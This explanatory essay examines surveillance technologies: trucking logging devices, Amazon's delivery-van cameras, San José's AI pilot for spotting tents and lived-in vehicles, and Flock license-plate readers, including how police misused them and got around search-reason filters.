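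### Truckers' logbooks become electronic

Long-haul truckers went through a similar change under a government mandate. US law generally limits them to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour window. FreightWaves explains that many are paid by the mile, so they have a reason to keep driving. Drivers once recorded their hours in paper logs, which were easy to falsify. Since December 18, 2017, most trucks have needed an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records when the truck moves.

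The federal rule requiring monitoring devices in trucks was meant to prevent crashes caused by fatigue. The Department of Transportation had estimated that it would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. The University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices* describes how Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested that expectation with data on four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018.

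The researchers compared small trucking companies, which had probably waited until the deadline to install the devices, with eight large ones that had installed them years earlier. The large companies served as a control group because the mandate changed little for them. If unsafe-driving violations rose by five per 1,000 inspections at small companies and by two at large ones, for example, the researchers would attribute the difference of three to the mandate and the other two to something that affected everyone, such as stricter policing.

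After the mandate, truckers complied with the hours rules much more often, and companies with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations. EHS Today's *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019) reported that the most serious hours violations fell by about 36% at first and by more than 50% once the government strictly enforced the rule. But unsafe-driving violations, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26% at single-truck companies. Crashes among small companies did not fall and may have risen.

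The researchers attribute this to drivers hurrying to cover the same distance in fewer hours. The devices recorded hours but not most forms of dangerous driving, so drivers replaced hours violations with violations that would go unrecorded. If dangerous driving causes more fatal crashes than fatigue does, as the researchers argue from earlier studies, this could make roads less safe.

The study depends on the assumption that large and small companies would otherwise have changed in similar ways. That is debatable, since large companies differ from small ones in training, equipment and routes. Steve Bryan, chief executive of the data firm Vigillo, reached a different conclusion about speeding. In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, he reported a "very dramatic decrease" in speeding violations across the industry from the eight months before strict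 enforcement began, on April 1, 2018, to the eight months after.

Bryan's result does not refute the finding by Scott and his colleagues, because he looked at the whole industry, where a fall at large companies could hide a rise at small ones. He also compared a mostly fall and winter period with a mostly spring and summer one, and his "before" period included more than three months when the mandate was already in force. Scott and his colleagues have the better design for estimating the mandate's effect on small companies, but Bryan's numbers are a reason not to extend their finding on speeding to all trucks.

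The share of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45% in 2018 to 5.07% in 2023, according to FreightWaves' *DOT*, but the Department of Transportation argued that new hours rules, pandemic exemptions and a drug-testing database made it hard to isolate the mandate's effect.

Amazon's vans could have the same problem as the trucks. The cameras detect more kinds of dangerous driving than a logging device does, so drivers have fewer ways to make up time on the road without triggering an alert. But time pressure can still lead drivers to skip breaks or run between doors. Stanley argued that the cameras treat a problem that Amazon's delivery targets may create. Amazon denies setting fixed quotas and told Eidelson that routes include breaks and that drivers finish the vast majority of them on time or early.

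### How employers built on the logging rule

Most single-truck companies have no manager to watch the driver, so the study mainly shows how truckers responded to the government's limit. Karen Levy, a professor of information science at Cornell University, examined what larger employers did with the devices. Her *Labor Under Many Eyes*, which draws on her book *Data Driven*, compares the mandate to a law requiring everyone to buy a phone that makes calls. Almost every phone on sale also has a camera, internet access and GPS, so the law would in effect require a smartphone.

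Logging devices also often came as part of a "fleet management system". These systems can show a manager how fast a truck is going, how much fuel it uses and whether the driver has left the planned route. Some include cameras that check the driver's eyelids for signs of tiredness. Once a company had to buy a device anyway, adding these functions cost relatively little. Levy calls the result "surveillance interoperability". The government, employers and businesses such as insurers have different goals, but each one's monitoring makes the others' easier.

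This kind of management predates the mandate. Two years before the rule took effect, *The Contexts of Control* (Levy, 2015) described systems that sent detailed information about truckers' location and behavior to distant dispatchers. The mandate then brought a connected device into trucks whose owners might not otherwise have bought one. Levy told FreightWaves that the device becomes a "backbone" for performance management, but conceded that the government's own requirement may have been fairly limited (*Book by Cornell professor takes skeptical look at ELDs, surveillance*).

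Regulators had foreseen part of the problem. FMCSA's 2015 rule, *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents*, covers harassment complaints, drivers' access to their own records and a mute function. The logging device must also track all of the truck's miles and label any not assigned to a driver, according to HDT's *3 Ways ELDs Should Help Prevent Driver Coercion*. That makes it harder for a dispatcher to get someone to drive extra hours off the record.

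These protections mainly concern pressure to break the hours rules, so they do little for a trucker whose boss uses the same system to ask why he stopped for 40 minutes. Levy reports that regulators knew many companies would buy the fuller systems and relied on those systems in some of their cost-benefit estimates. They discussed limiting the additional uses but did not limit them.

Levy suggests separating the technologies again, so that the legally required part collects only the data needed to enforce the law. This would work best for tracking driving hours, because a regulator needs to know when the truck moved and little else. Separation is much harder for a camera, because the same clip of a driver looking at a phone can be evidence for both a safety warning and a pay cut.

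### Who decides what an alert costs

Netradyne builds the software that recognizes a stop sign or a lowered head, but Amazon can influence what it detects. In 2021, Amazon's training video listed mask wearing, a pandemic health rule unrelated to driving, among the behaviors the cameras would monitor. Amazon then dropped the plan. This is a small example of how easily a company can consider new uses for cameras already in place.

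Amazon also set the weights, the ratings, the bonus per package and the conditions for deactivation. The contractor controlled warnings and drivers' incentives, but it had limited room to be lenient because much of its income depended on the score. Amazon wrote talking points for contractors to use when they introduced the cameras. The talking points included an assurance that Amazon had "taken privacy seriously".

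In their accounts, Amazon, its contractors and the drivers mention no Netradyne rule that restricts using the cameras for discipline. In 2021 Netradyne advertised driver scores that managers could see in real time, and it still promotes scores and coaching as reasons to buy. Customers who rank their drivers are therefore using the product roughly as sold, and Netradyne could hardly call that misuse. Knightscope similarly could not disown the removal of loiterers after advertising it.

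A total ban on using the footage to discipline drivers would be a poor rule. An employer that knows a driver keeps running red lights and does nothing puts other people in danger, and a victim's lawyer would ask why it ignored the clips. The stronger objections are to specific practices that don't make drivers safer, such as docking a driver's pay because another car cut in, or refusing to review a disputed clip. False alarms may even reduce safety, since people learn to ignore a device that is often wrong.

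The contractor in Washington who spoke to Vice gave a harsher explanation, that Amazon was really using the cameras to avoid paying bonuses. The scoring system fits that explanation, but it also fits a sincere safety program that tolerates too many errors. Total bonus payments before and after the cameras arrived would be better evidence than either party's account, although a drop could also mean that the cameras had detected more dangerous driving.

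Netradyne is in a better position to limit abuse than a robot maker, because the events pass through its own system. It could count an alert only after a person confirmed it, exclude close-following events when another vehicle had just cut in, or send minor alerts only to the driver. Each change would make the product less useful to some managers, and human review would cost money. Netradyne would still not see the contractor's phone call or the text message that canceled everyone's incentive pay.

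Law can also set such limits. The EU has banned emotion recognition at work, and France has fined Amazon over its warehouse monitoring. In the United States, limits depend largely on whether workers can bargain for them.

### Bargaining over the cameras

UPS, a rival delivery company, employs its drivers directly, and they have a union. Some opposed its use of cameras, as Stanley noted, and they could negotiate with their employer. A union contract can leave the cameras in place but limit how the company uses the footage and alerts. It might allow footage only for coaching and crash investigations, require the company to show a driver the clip before any penalty, or forbid discipline based only on an automated alert.

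Of these clauses, a coaching-only rule protects drivers most, but it would be hard to defend after a driver had ignored ten warnings about a phone. A rule against relying on an alert alone would let the company punish that driver and would help the man with the itchy beard. It would help Derek only if the reviewer also had to consider who caused the event. Companies can weaken either rule by watching a driver more closely after an alert and then citing what a supervisor saw.

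Amazon's drivers have struggled to establish which company they can bargain with. In 2023, drivers at Battle-Tested Strategies, a contractor in Palmdale, California, joined the Teamsters union. The National Labor Relations Board's prosecutors argued in a 2024 complaint that Amazon was the drivers' joint employer and had to negotiate with them. In April 2026, under a new general counsel who had represented Amazon as an outside lawyer, the prosecutors agreed to a settlement.

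A judge approved the settlement in May. FreightWaves' *Amazon scores big win at NLRB over whether it's a joint employer* reports that an estimated 84 people would get two weeks' pay, and that the settlement expressly avoids any admission that Amazon was their employer. The union sought to appeal. Amazon said that none of the union's claims had been found true and that the contractor had lost its contract over repeated safety violations.

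Unless Amazon is found to be a joint employer, a union could win a clause on cameras from a contractor that has no power to carry it out. The contractor could promise not to punish drivers for unreviewed alerts, but Amazon could still count those alerts in the scorecard, cut the contractor's bonus or deactivate the driver. Bills in New York and Chicago would require companies such as Amazon to employ their delivery drivers directly, and Teamsters members rallied against the contractor system in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Drivers, Teamsters Rally Against DSP Model on Cyber Monday* (2026). Amazon has warned that the New York bill could force it to consider moving delivery operations out of the city. Several contractors also oppose that bill and say they run their own businesses. If either bill passed, drivers could negotiate over the scores with Amazon, which sets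 them.

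## Road-inspection cameras trained to find tents and lived-in vehicles, San José

Netradyne's cameras could already recognize a phone or an unfastened seatbelt when Amazon put them in its vans. San José, a California city of almost a million people, asked several developers for a less common kind of software that could detect from a passing car whether people were living in a parked vehicle.

San José began its Road Safety Conditions Pilot in December 2023. A city-owned Toyota with half a dozen small cameras drove through the south of the city, and private companies ran the footage through their own AI systems. The car had made three trips by April 2024, according to The Star's *This US city is using AI to detect homeless camps* (2024). AI experts and homeless advocates told reporters that San José appeared to be the first US city to look for tents or inhabited RVs this way. The city also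 wanted the software to find potholes, illegal dumping, graffiti and parking violations, as other cities' systems already did.

Tent detection was at an earlier stage. Blue Dome Technologies, one of the companies, was mainly detecting road hazards but also training its model to recognize growing encampments, according to KTVU's *City of San Jose testing use of AI to identify potholes*. Its camera was a GoPro on a city vehicle.

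### How a detector gets a new target

An object detector is a model that draws boxes around things in an image and gives each box a category and a confidence score. To add a category, a team collects images, such as video from city vehicles, and people draw a box around each example and label it "pothole", for instance, or "RV". Training software repeatedly compares the model's boxes and labels with the human ones and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. Someone then sets a threshold, the confidence score above which the system reports a detection. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false alarms. Each report goes to a city department with a location.

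The contested purpose comes from the training labels. The same video can be used to find potholes or people, but a pothole detector will not flag a van with someone asleep inside. Somebody has to make "lived-in vehicle" a category and label examples of it.

Those examples are harder to label than potholes because an image usually doesn't show whether someone lives in a car. Xloop Digital, another of the companies, had its software look for litter on the road, lines of parked RVs and unexpected objects, such as a coffee maker on a dashboard. Software using these signs could flag a contractor who eats breakfast in his van and miss a woman who sleeps in a tidy car and moves it every morning.

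San José's vendors took part knowingly, because they had to train their systems to find tents and lived-in vehicles. Masaf Dawood, a vice president at Xloop, said no city had asked the company to identify lived-in vehicles before. The San Francisco SPCA, by contrast, could send its rented robot onto the sidewalk without asking the maker for a new function.

By the spring of 2024, a vendor that knew its system was looking for tents and lived-in vehicles could not convincingly say it didn't know whether a detection would bring a social worker or a tow truck. Mayor Matt Mahan was publicly promising to "end the era of encampments", and the city council had agreed to develop new tow-away zones and a ban on RVs near schools. The vendors quoted in news reports mentioned no rules of their own about what the city could do with a detection. The city's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment*, however,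 allowed vendors to use footage from the pilot only for purposes the city had authorized.

Newer software may make developers less aware of such requests. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, can often find a new kind of object from a written description, without labeled examples. A customer could type "van with covered windows and belongings outside" and the developer might never know, unless it logged searches or blocked some of them.

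### What the software found and missed

The US Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarizes the city's results from the first phase, which ended in July 2024.

| Target | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Potholes | 97% true positive rate |
| Trash and debris | 88% accuracy, with some concern that the software mistook encampments for trash |
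| Recreational vehicles | 70% accuracy |
| Lived-in vehicles | 12.5% accuracy |
| Vehicles parked for over 72 hours | Unreliable, because the model lost track of vehicles that moved slightly |
| Tents and graffiti | No result; the city dropped both targets |

City staff checked the detections against the footage, so the figures don't depend only on the vendors' word. But staff couldn't be sure from the video which cars were lived in either, so 12.5% is a rough figure.

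It is also unclear what the figure measures. A true positive rate normally means recall, the share of real cases that the software finds, rather than precision, the share of its detections that are correct. The summary does not define "accuracy" for the other targets.

If 12.5% is the precision and the software flags 400 cars as lived-in, only 50 of them are. The other 350 belong to people who live elsewhere and perhaps keep a messy car. If an outreach worker spends 15 minutes checking each of those 350, the city loses almost 88 hours of staff time and the owners lose nothing. If an officer instead relies on the flag and leaves a notice to move the car within 72 hours, an owner who is away for a week could come home to find it towed.

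If 12.5% is the recall, the software would find about one in eight lived-in cars, and the number of cars it wrongly flagged would be unknown.

Low precision is hard to avoid when the target is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 parked cars are lived-in, and a fairly good detector finds 70 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. That adds 495 false detections, for a precision of about 12%. Dawood expected the results to improve as the software analyzed thousands more images, though never to reach 100%. Newer models would probably do better than those of 2024.

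Better software would help the owners of the 350 cars but would not address the advocates' main concern, which is for the people in the other 50.

### Cleaner streets or a lost home

San José said it started the pilot because residents called its 311 line thousands of times a year about vehicles that looked abandoned. Khaled Tawfik, the city's chief information officer, said the city wanted to know which vehicles people were living in so it could send outreach teams. Many residents wanted firmer action. Students at a high school in East San José, for example, pressed the city to ban RVs near schools, saying homeless people had broken into school buildings and left needles on lunch tables.

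Officials told vendors to have their systems ignore faces and license plates, and Tawfik said his department shared nothing with the police during the pilot. Mahan said the city was "not interested in the individual identities of people who are living outside", but that it needed to know where all the lived-in vehicles were "so that we can manage them".

Those two statements are compatible, so blurring a license plate does little to reassure someone who fears losing an RV, since a tow truck needs only the location. The city's rules for the pilot barred it from identifying individuals, investigating immigration status and monitoring people engaged in legal activity, but they left some room for other uses because police could request stored footage. The list of authorized uses covered parking violations and abandoned vehicles but did not name tents or lived-in vehicles. "Abandoned" does not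 clearly describe a vehicle that someone lives in, so a resident who read only that list would not have learned of the most disputed target, although officials discussed it openly with reporters.

Todd Langton, who runs the homeless advocacy group Agape Silicon Valley, feared the program could "turbo charge" the removal of RVs. He said towing takes away a person's shelter and often their documents, medication and other belongings. Scott Wagers, another advocate, told KTVU that the public might see another tool and ask, "a tool for what?" He thought the solution was housing.

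Tami Rule, who moved into an RV with her husband after a fire destroyed their apartment, worried mostly about strangers gawking at footage of the things they kept outside. She said she wouldn't mind if the footage helped somebody understand what living in a camper was like.

The city's case depends heavily on what it could offer the people it found. It had about 6,300 homeless residents, roughly 70% of whom lived outdoors or in vehicles, and too few shelter beds for them. It had opened tiny homes and a guarded parking lot for RVs, and was building more. Being detected could help a person who gets one of those places.

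### How the law changed what a detection can lead to

When the pilot began, San José had limited power to punish people for sleeping outside. In *Martin v. Boise*, the federal appeals court that covers California had barred cities from enforcing camping bans against homeless people when they outnumbered the "practically available" shelter beds. The US Supreme Court ended that rule on June 28, 2024, about a month before the pilot's first phase finished. In *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson*, it held by six votes to three that enforcing general laws against camping on public property is not "cruel and unusual punishment". The ruling matters most for tents, because cities could already tow vehicles for breaking parking rules.

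A year later, San José's council voted 9–2 to adopt a policy called Responsibility to Shelter, according to KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster. The policy added accepting shelter to the expectations in the city's code of conduct for encampments. Under the process KQED (2025) described before the vote, outreach workers would make several offers of shelter. If a person kept refusing, a new police unit could come to the site and make arrests for misdemeanors such as trespassing or illegal dumping. Arrest is not automatic, and The Independent reported that outreach workers and officers would decide when to escalate.

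Mahan argued that neighborhoods would stop supporting new shelters if tents remained beside them. County leaders, who run the jail and the treatment programs, called the arrests "unnecessary and ineffective". San José had more than 3,000 shelter units at the time, while an estimated 5,477 people lived without shelter. Butch Larson, homeless since 2012 and living in a riverside camp, said he would probably be the first to go to jail over the plan. His neighbor Riley thought people should accept help "even if it's not a mansion".

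Early in 2024, the city could send an outreach worker or a cleanup crew to a tent marked on its map. Under the new policy, the outreach worker's visit may also be the first step toward an arrest. There is no sign that San José has used the cameras' detections for this. If it did, a detection would have more serious consequences, even with the same software.

### What happened to the pilot

The city removed tents from the pilot because of limited capacity and privacy concerns. It is less clear whether it also removed lived-in vehicles, since its September 2025 press release, *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy*, still listed them among the things the AI was trained to spot. The release gave the results for potholes and trash but not the 12.5% figure.

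A second phase, with a $260,000 grant from the Toyota Mobility Foundation, focused on bike lanes and sidewalks. StateScoop's *San Jose, California, reports success with AI-powered streets pilot projects* says the software looked for hazards such as potholes, illegal dumping and debris, and flagged nearly 70% of issues before residents did. The article does not mention lived-in vehicles, so the city may have quietly stopped trying to detect them.

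Removing the tent label does not fully protect people in tents, because a trash detector can still flag their belongings. Arias of US Ignite, a nonprofit that supports the project, describes a planned system that would send detections straight to city departments, with "No need for a human being in the process" to verify them. Residents who answered the city's survey were comfortable with the AI only if people oversaw it. Human oversight is the better choice at least for trash, because a crew that clears a pile of bedding may throw away someone's medicine, while a mistaken report of a traffic cone only wastes a trip. A tent label could help protect these belongings. Los Angeles leaves homeless encampments out of its street-cleanliness ratings, according to Esri, a mapping software company, and software that followed the same rule would have to recognize encampments to skip them.

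San José cleared lived-in vehicles anyway, using people to find them. *San José to Launch Pilot Program Addressing Oversized and Lived-in Vehicles* (Office of Mayor Matt Mahan, 2024) reports that transportation staff counted just over 900 oversized or probably lived-in vehicles by hand over two months. The city used the count to help choose tow-away zones. The number fell from 960 in January 2025 to 385 by mid-2026, according to San José Spotlight's *RV bans in San Jose reduce vehicles on streets by 60%*. The city towed more than 5,467 vehicles of all kinds in a year, up from fewer than 4,000 the year before.

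Officials credit the program with making neighborhoods cleaner and safer, but the city doesn't track where the people went. Some got housing or motel rooms, some moved to other streets, and some now live in tents, including a man whose vehicle the city towed.

The removals would therefore have continued even if a developer had refused to build the detector, though perhaps more slowly. A hand count takes two months, while cameras on street sweepers could produce a new map every week and let the city track an RV that had moved two blocks.

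Few cities seem to have copied San José's search for inhabited vehicles. San Francisco, Oakland, Fremont and Mountain View all said in 2024 that they had no plans to track encampments with AI. Cameras that look for neglected property have spread further. Data-Smart City Solutions' *New Tools to Improve the Quality of City Spaces* reported in September 2026 that Dallas had put them on yard-waste trucks and Cleveland on a city car. Both cities used a vision-language system from the company City Detect. The publication lists high weeds, graffiti and dumped tires among the system's targets, but not tents. Cleveland officials review the pictures before anyone inspects a site.

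In Dallas, about 80% of property owners fix the problem themselves when the city sends them a letter. Letters would work poorly for encampments, because a person in a tent can usually comply only by leaving.

San José dropped encampments as a target, but a research group in San Diego County maps them and uses AI to track their movement over time (Baumann, 2026, *Geospatial Technology Transforms Research on Homelessness in San Diego County*). The group wants to understand the social and environmental conditions in which homeless people live. Its maps could help a clinic decide where to send a nurse, but they could also help a city decide which camp to clear next.

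## License-plate readers sold to solve crime and searched for other ends

License-plate readers record every plate that passes, whereas San José told the vendors in its road-safety pilot to ignore plates. Police departments across the United States let one another search these records. The largest supplier, the Atlanta company Flock Safety, markets its cameras as a way to solve crimes and find missing people. Its software prompts officers to enter a reason for each search, logs the reason and blocks some searches because of it. This makes Flock's system a good test of how well technical restrictions and audit logs work.

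### From a passing car to a search in another state

Flock has installed more than 120,000 cameras since 2017, and they record about 20 billion plate scans a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). The cameras photograph passing cars, and software reads each plate and stores it with the time, the place, and features such as the car's make and color. Police can reportedly search without a plate number, using a car's model or even a bumper sticker. The system also checks each plate against "hotlists" of wanted vehicles and alerts officers to a match.

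By default, only the customer that paid for a camera can search its data. A police department can also share its data with nearby agencies or join Flock's National Lookup, which lets every enrolled agency search the others' cameras. Agencies must contribute their own data to use it. US Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon described the system in a letter to Flock's chief executive (Wyden, 2025). The company had told him that 75% of its police customers had enrolled by August 2025.

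The small town of Bridgewater, Virginia, has five Flock cameras. According to Ban the Cams' *One sleepy Virginia town. Nearly 7 million hits on its surveillance network* (2025), more than 4,600 agencies accessed their data nearly 7 million times in a year, or about 19,000 times a day. Most of these searches were probably for cars that had never been in Bridgewater, because a nationwide search checks every enrolled network at once.

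On May 9, 2025, an officer at the Johnson County Sheriff's Office in Texas used Flock's license-plate readers to look for a woman. The officer entered the reason as "had an abortion, search for female", according to the Dallas Observer. The search covered about 83,000 cameras, including some in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal, Marcus reported in The Independent. It found a few matches in Dallas.

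The search also appeared in the logs of the departments whose cameras it had checked, which is how the public learned of it. Rose Terse, a user of the records site MuckRock, had requested the police logs of Yakima and Prosser, Washington. The same entry appeared in the log of Mount Prospect, Illinois, according to *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide for a Woman*, Reader Supported News' reprint of a 404 Media story. Nobody in those three places had to approve the search.

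### A welfare check or a criminal investigation

Sheriff Adam King told 404 Media that the woman's family feared she would bleed to death and that his office wanted to get her to a hospital. "It was about her safety," he said. Flock supported this account and called media reports "false," "misleading" and "clickbait."

Records that EFF later obtained contradict much of the sheriff's account. Deputies had opened a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus", logged evidence of the abortion and consulted prosecutors about possibly charging the woman. The case began when a man called officers to a house and said he believed she had taken abortion pills. They ran the license-plate search within hours. According to The Record, the search came two weeks after the abortion, which makes the sheriff's description of an emergency harder to believe.

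The case file and a sworn affidavit show that the search was part of a criminal investigation, which King and Flock had denied, although they don't prove that nobody was worried about her. The reason typed for the search, "had an abortion, search for female," could not have settled the dispute because it fits both accounts.

### Searches for immigration authorities

ICE had no contract with Flock in early 2025, but it could get searches done by asking local police. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* revealed the practice that May, using a log that researchers had requested from the police in Danville, Illinois. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine that summarized the findings, local and state police around the country had made more than 4,000 searches for immigration-related reasons in about 11 months. WHRO (2025), a public broadcaster in Virginia,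 found a similar pattern there, with police from other states making about nine in ten of the immigration-related searches.

Some federal agencies also had their own accounts, although Flock had told customers that it had no relationship with the Department of Homeland Security. In August 2025, Flock's chief executive acknowledged limited pilots with Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a division of ICE (Langley, 2025, *Ensuring Local Compliance*). He wrote that the company's earlier statements had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information". Flock told Wyden's staff that CBP had made about 200 searches and HSI about 175.

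Flock paused its federal pilots that month. The 375 searches were less than a tenth of the number that local police had made for immigration-related reasons in the Danville log. The two counts cover different periods, but immigration searches probably remained possible through local police, who ran more of them. 404 Media later found that Florida's wildlife police had run dozens of searches for ICE.

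**Illinois.** The abortion search led the Illinois secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, to audit how 12 local police agencies shared Flock data. His office found that CBP had gained access to Illinois cameras and ordered Flock to end that access. A 2023 state law forbids sharing plate data to enforce immigration or abortion laws, and Giannoulias said Flock had broken it. An Associated Press report reproduced by Capitol Fax (2025) noted that he did not say CBP had been seeking immigration-related information. Flock told Illinois Times that the agency might have been investigating human trafficking. The audit did not establish why CBP searched the data. Giannoulias also said that Flock had no safeguards to stop out-of-state police from breaking the Illinois law, according to Capitol News Illinois, and the Texas search supports that claim.

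The University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) used public records to examine federal access to license-plate reader data in Washington State. At least eight police agencies had enabled direct sharing with the US Border Patrol at some point in 2025. The Border Patrol also had access to other agencies' data without their explicit authorization. Counting every kind of access, at least 18 agencies were involved, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Border Patrol, ICE tapped into Washington police surveillance systems*.

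Government Technology's *Feds Searched Security Systems at Washington Police Agencies* reported that police officials in Renton, Auburn and Lakewood said they learned of the federal searches from the researchers. Flock had given departments logs they could use to notice outside searches, but several other agencies said they had never consulted theirs. Those agencies refused to release the logs, arguing that logs they had never consulted were not public records.

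Flock Safety complained of "many mischaracterizations and factual errors" in its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025) and said the researchers had not contacted it. The study is strong evidence that the Border Patrol could search these cameras, but weaker evidence of how often it did so for immigration enforcement.

Hotlists also allow plate readers to be used for other ends. Agencies commonly let Flock compare passing plates with FBI lists, one of which targets immigrants on ICE's behalf, according to EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026). These alerts are automatic and involve no typed search reason, so a filter that checks search reasons cannot catch them.

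### Protests and former partners

EFF also collected search logs from many agencies and found that more than 50 federal, state and local agencies had run hundreds of protest-related searches over about a year. Some were run around the "No Kings" protests against President Trump in June and October 2025. These findings come from *Cops Used Flock to Monitor No Kings Protests Around the Country*, a 404 Media article reposted on Poliverso. In an earlier case, a California police department gave "immigration protest" as its reason for a search, according to 404 Media's *California Cops Investigate ‘Immigration Protest’ With AI-Camera System*.

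These entries are hard to interpret because an officer might type the name of a march either to find someone who threw a brick there or to check who had parked nearby. Police may have tracked some people for protesting, but the count doesn't measure how many.

Officers have also used the system for private reasons. A Washington Post investigation, also published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that authorities had charged at least 50 officers with misusing license-plate readers or accused them of it. Forty-six of the cases involved Flock's system. In 26 cases, investigators said the officer was spying on a wife, a girlfriend, an ex, an ex's new partner or a woman he wanted to meet.

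A Milwaukee officer accused of tracking a former partner had typed "investigation" as the reason for every search. One of the victims uncovered the searches by looking up her own plate on a website that publishes Flock logs, according to International Business Times UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*. The log exposed the searches only because outsiders had obtained it, and Virginia's recent law on plate readers now shields such logs from the public.

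### What a filter can learn from a typed reason

Vague reasons for searches are common. EFF gave Wyden's office data on 11.4 million nationwide searches from a six-month period. In more than 14% of them, or about 1.6 million, the only reason given was "investigation", with no case number.

Virginia officers still gave vague reasons for license-plate searches after a state law required agencies to report the specific purposes. The Virginia Center for Investigative Journalism examined 200,000 searches from the months that followed. They came from nearly 150 agencies, according to the Virginia Coalition for Open Government. WMRA (2026) reports that officers often entered abbreviations such as "CJ", "inv" and "T". An officer who enters "T" may have a good reason for the search, but a reviewer would have to ask what it was.

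In June 2025 Flock introduced a filter that blocks a search of a state's cameras when the reason an officer enters contains a term forbidden for that state, such as one related to abortion for Illinois. In July it agreed to extend the filter to Oregon at Wyden's request. The ACLU (2026) says officers quickly found they could get around the filter by typing "investigation" or "hehehe" as the reason.

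The filter can catch only officers who type the true reason for a search. That has some value, since many officers may not know another state's law, and some will stop when they learn that it forbids the search. But officers also learn from the filter which words to avoid.

A filter that blocks searches by their stated reason can also make the search log less informative. Suppose officers make 100 immigration searches of a city's cameras in a month and type "immigration" as the reason for 40 of them. When the city turns on the filter, it blocks those 40, and officers drop ten and repeat the other 30 with the word "investigation". Searches labeled "immigration" fall from 40 to none, but actual immigration searches fall only from 100 to 90, so a city that judged the filter by its log would wrongly conclude that the searches had stopped.

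A keyword filter can also block proper searches, such as one for a man who robbed people outside an immigration office. In the terms Mittal and Thakkar use for cryptographic keys, such a filter is neither sound nor complete.

As a safeguard, Flock let agencies require a case number from their officers. But those officers then did not have to give a reason when they searched other agencies' cameras, so Flock's filter had nothing to check. Flock removed the option on August 18, 2025, shortly after Wyden's office asked about it.

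In December 2025 Flock began requiring officers to pick an offense type from a menu based on the FBI's crime categories, according to Colwell's *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*. The menu prevents officers from entering text such as "hehehe". The ACLU objects that it simply gives officers a list of acceptable answers, whether or not they are true. The objection is fair, but a false menu selection is easier to disprove than a vague word such as "investigation", which gives a reviewer nothing specific to check. If an officer picks "stolen vehicle", the reviewer can ask which vehicle.

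### Testing the August 2026 changes

About a week after the Post's investigation appeared, Flock announced broader changes. In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Langley (2026) said the company would make several optional features mandatory for police customers by the end of the year.

| Change | What it makes harder | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
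| Case code for every search | Searching with no case to point to | Borrowing another case's code, or claiming an emergency, which the system flags for review |
| Offense filtering, which lets a city choose the offenses that outside agencies may search its cameras for | Openly searching for an excluded offense | Choosing a different offense |
| Audit Assistance, software that flags abnormal searches | Looking up one plate repeatedly, or running many searches late at night | A single improper search, or one that looks like normal work |
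| Automatic lockout of flagged users | Continuing after a flag | Misuse by the administrator who reviews the flags |
| Default storage of 7 days instead of 30 | Looking up older movements | Keeping data for longer, which existing customers may continue to do |

The Texas abortion search would probably have passed most of these safeguards. The deputies had opened a death investigation, so they could have supplied a case code and chosen a matching offense from the menu. The software might not have flagged a single search as abnormal. Deleting older data would not have stopped the deputies, because they wanted to know where the woman was at that moment. A city in Illinois could have kept them out only by excluding the offense they chose. With the menu in place, the search might have been logged as "death investigation", and Terse's records request would have turned up nothing remarkable.

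The changes should do more against stalking. An officer following a former girlfriend has no case to cite and must invent or borrow one for each search. According to Techlicious, the software is designed to detect repeated searches for one plate, even when they are entered under different case numbers. In August 2026 the police in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees, four of them officers, over alleged misuse that included searching for friends and family. The department said it had learned of the misuse through Flock's audit function, according to *Flock announces changes amid backlash over its license plate reader network* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026).

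The ACLU points out that nobody can tell whether Flock's software catches 95% of the officers who misuse the system or 5%, because nobody knows how many do. Flock reasonably keeps the software's criteria secret so that officers can't evade them, but it could still let an independent tester evaluate the software. The tester could mix searches from known cases of misuse into ordinary logs, then count how many of them the software flagged and how many legitimate searches it flagged by mistake.

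Reviewing flagged searches looks manageable on average. The searches in EFF's data came to about 63,000 a day. If the software flagged 1% of them, Flock's 7,000 police agencies would each check about one search every 11 days. Large departments would have far more to check. The Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm suing Norfolk, Virginia, over its cameras, says too few people audit searches there. In some towns the reviewer is the police chief. Marci Bakely's former boyfriend was a police chief in Georgia when he searched for her plate hundreds of times, and prosecutors charged him with stalking. She called the changes a "temporary Band-Aid".

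Shorter storage is the strongest of the changes because it limits every search, whatever an officer types. In an Oklahoma case described below, one search returned a month of a driver's movements, with more than 50 sightings. If the sightings were spread evenly, a seven-day limit would have left about 12. The harm to investigations may be modest, since Langley says officers make over 90% of searches without a full plate within a week. The remaining searches could include some for slow murder inquiries, so Flock will let detectives preserve data for an active case. But the new limit is a default. Customers that now keep data for 30 days can continue to do so, and an agency can keep it for up to a year if an elected official or governing body approves.

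About a third of Flock's police customers turned on the audit software while it was voluntary. Langley told the Post he had expected local lawmakers to make such features compulsory, but "they haven't." Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project replied that there was "no reason" Flock couldn't have required case numbers from the start. Flock had wanted its customers' governments to impose the rules, but it imposed them itself in one announcement.

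### The evidence on solving crime

Flock says its technology assists in more than a million solved crimes a year. The Post reports the company's figure as a million crimes that the cameras help officers *investigate*, which is a weaker claim. Neither figure shows how many of those crimes police would have solved without the cameras.

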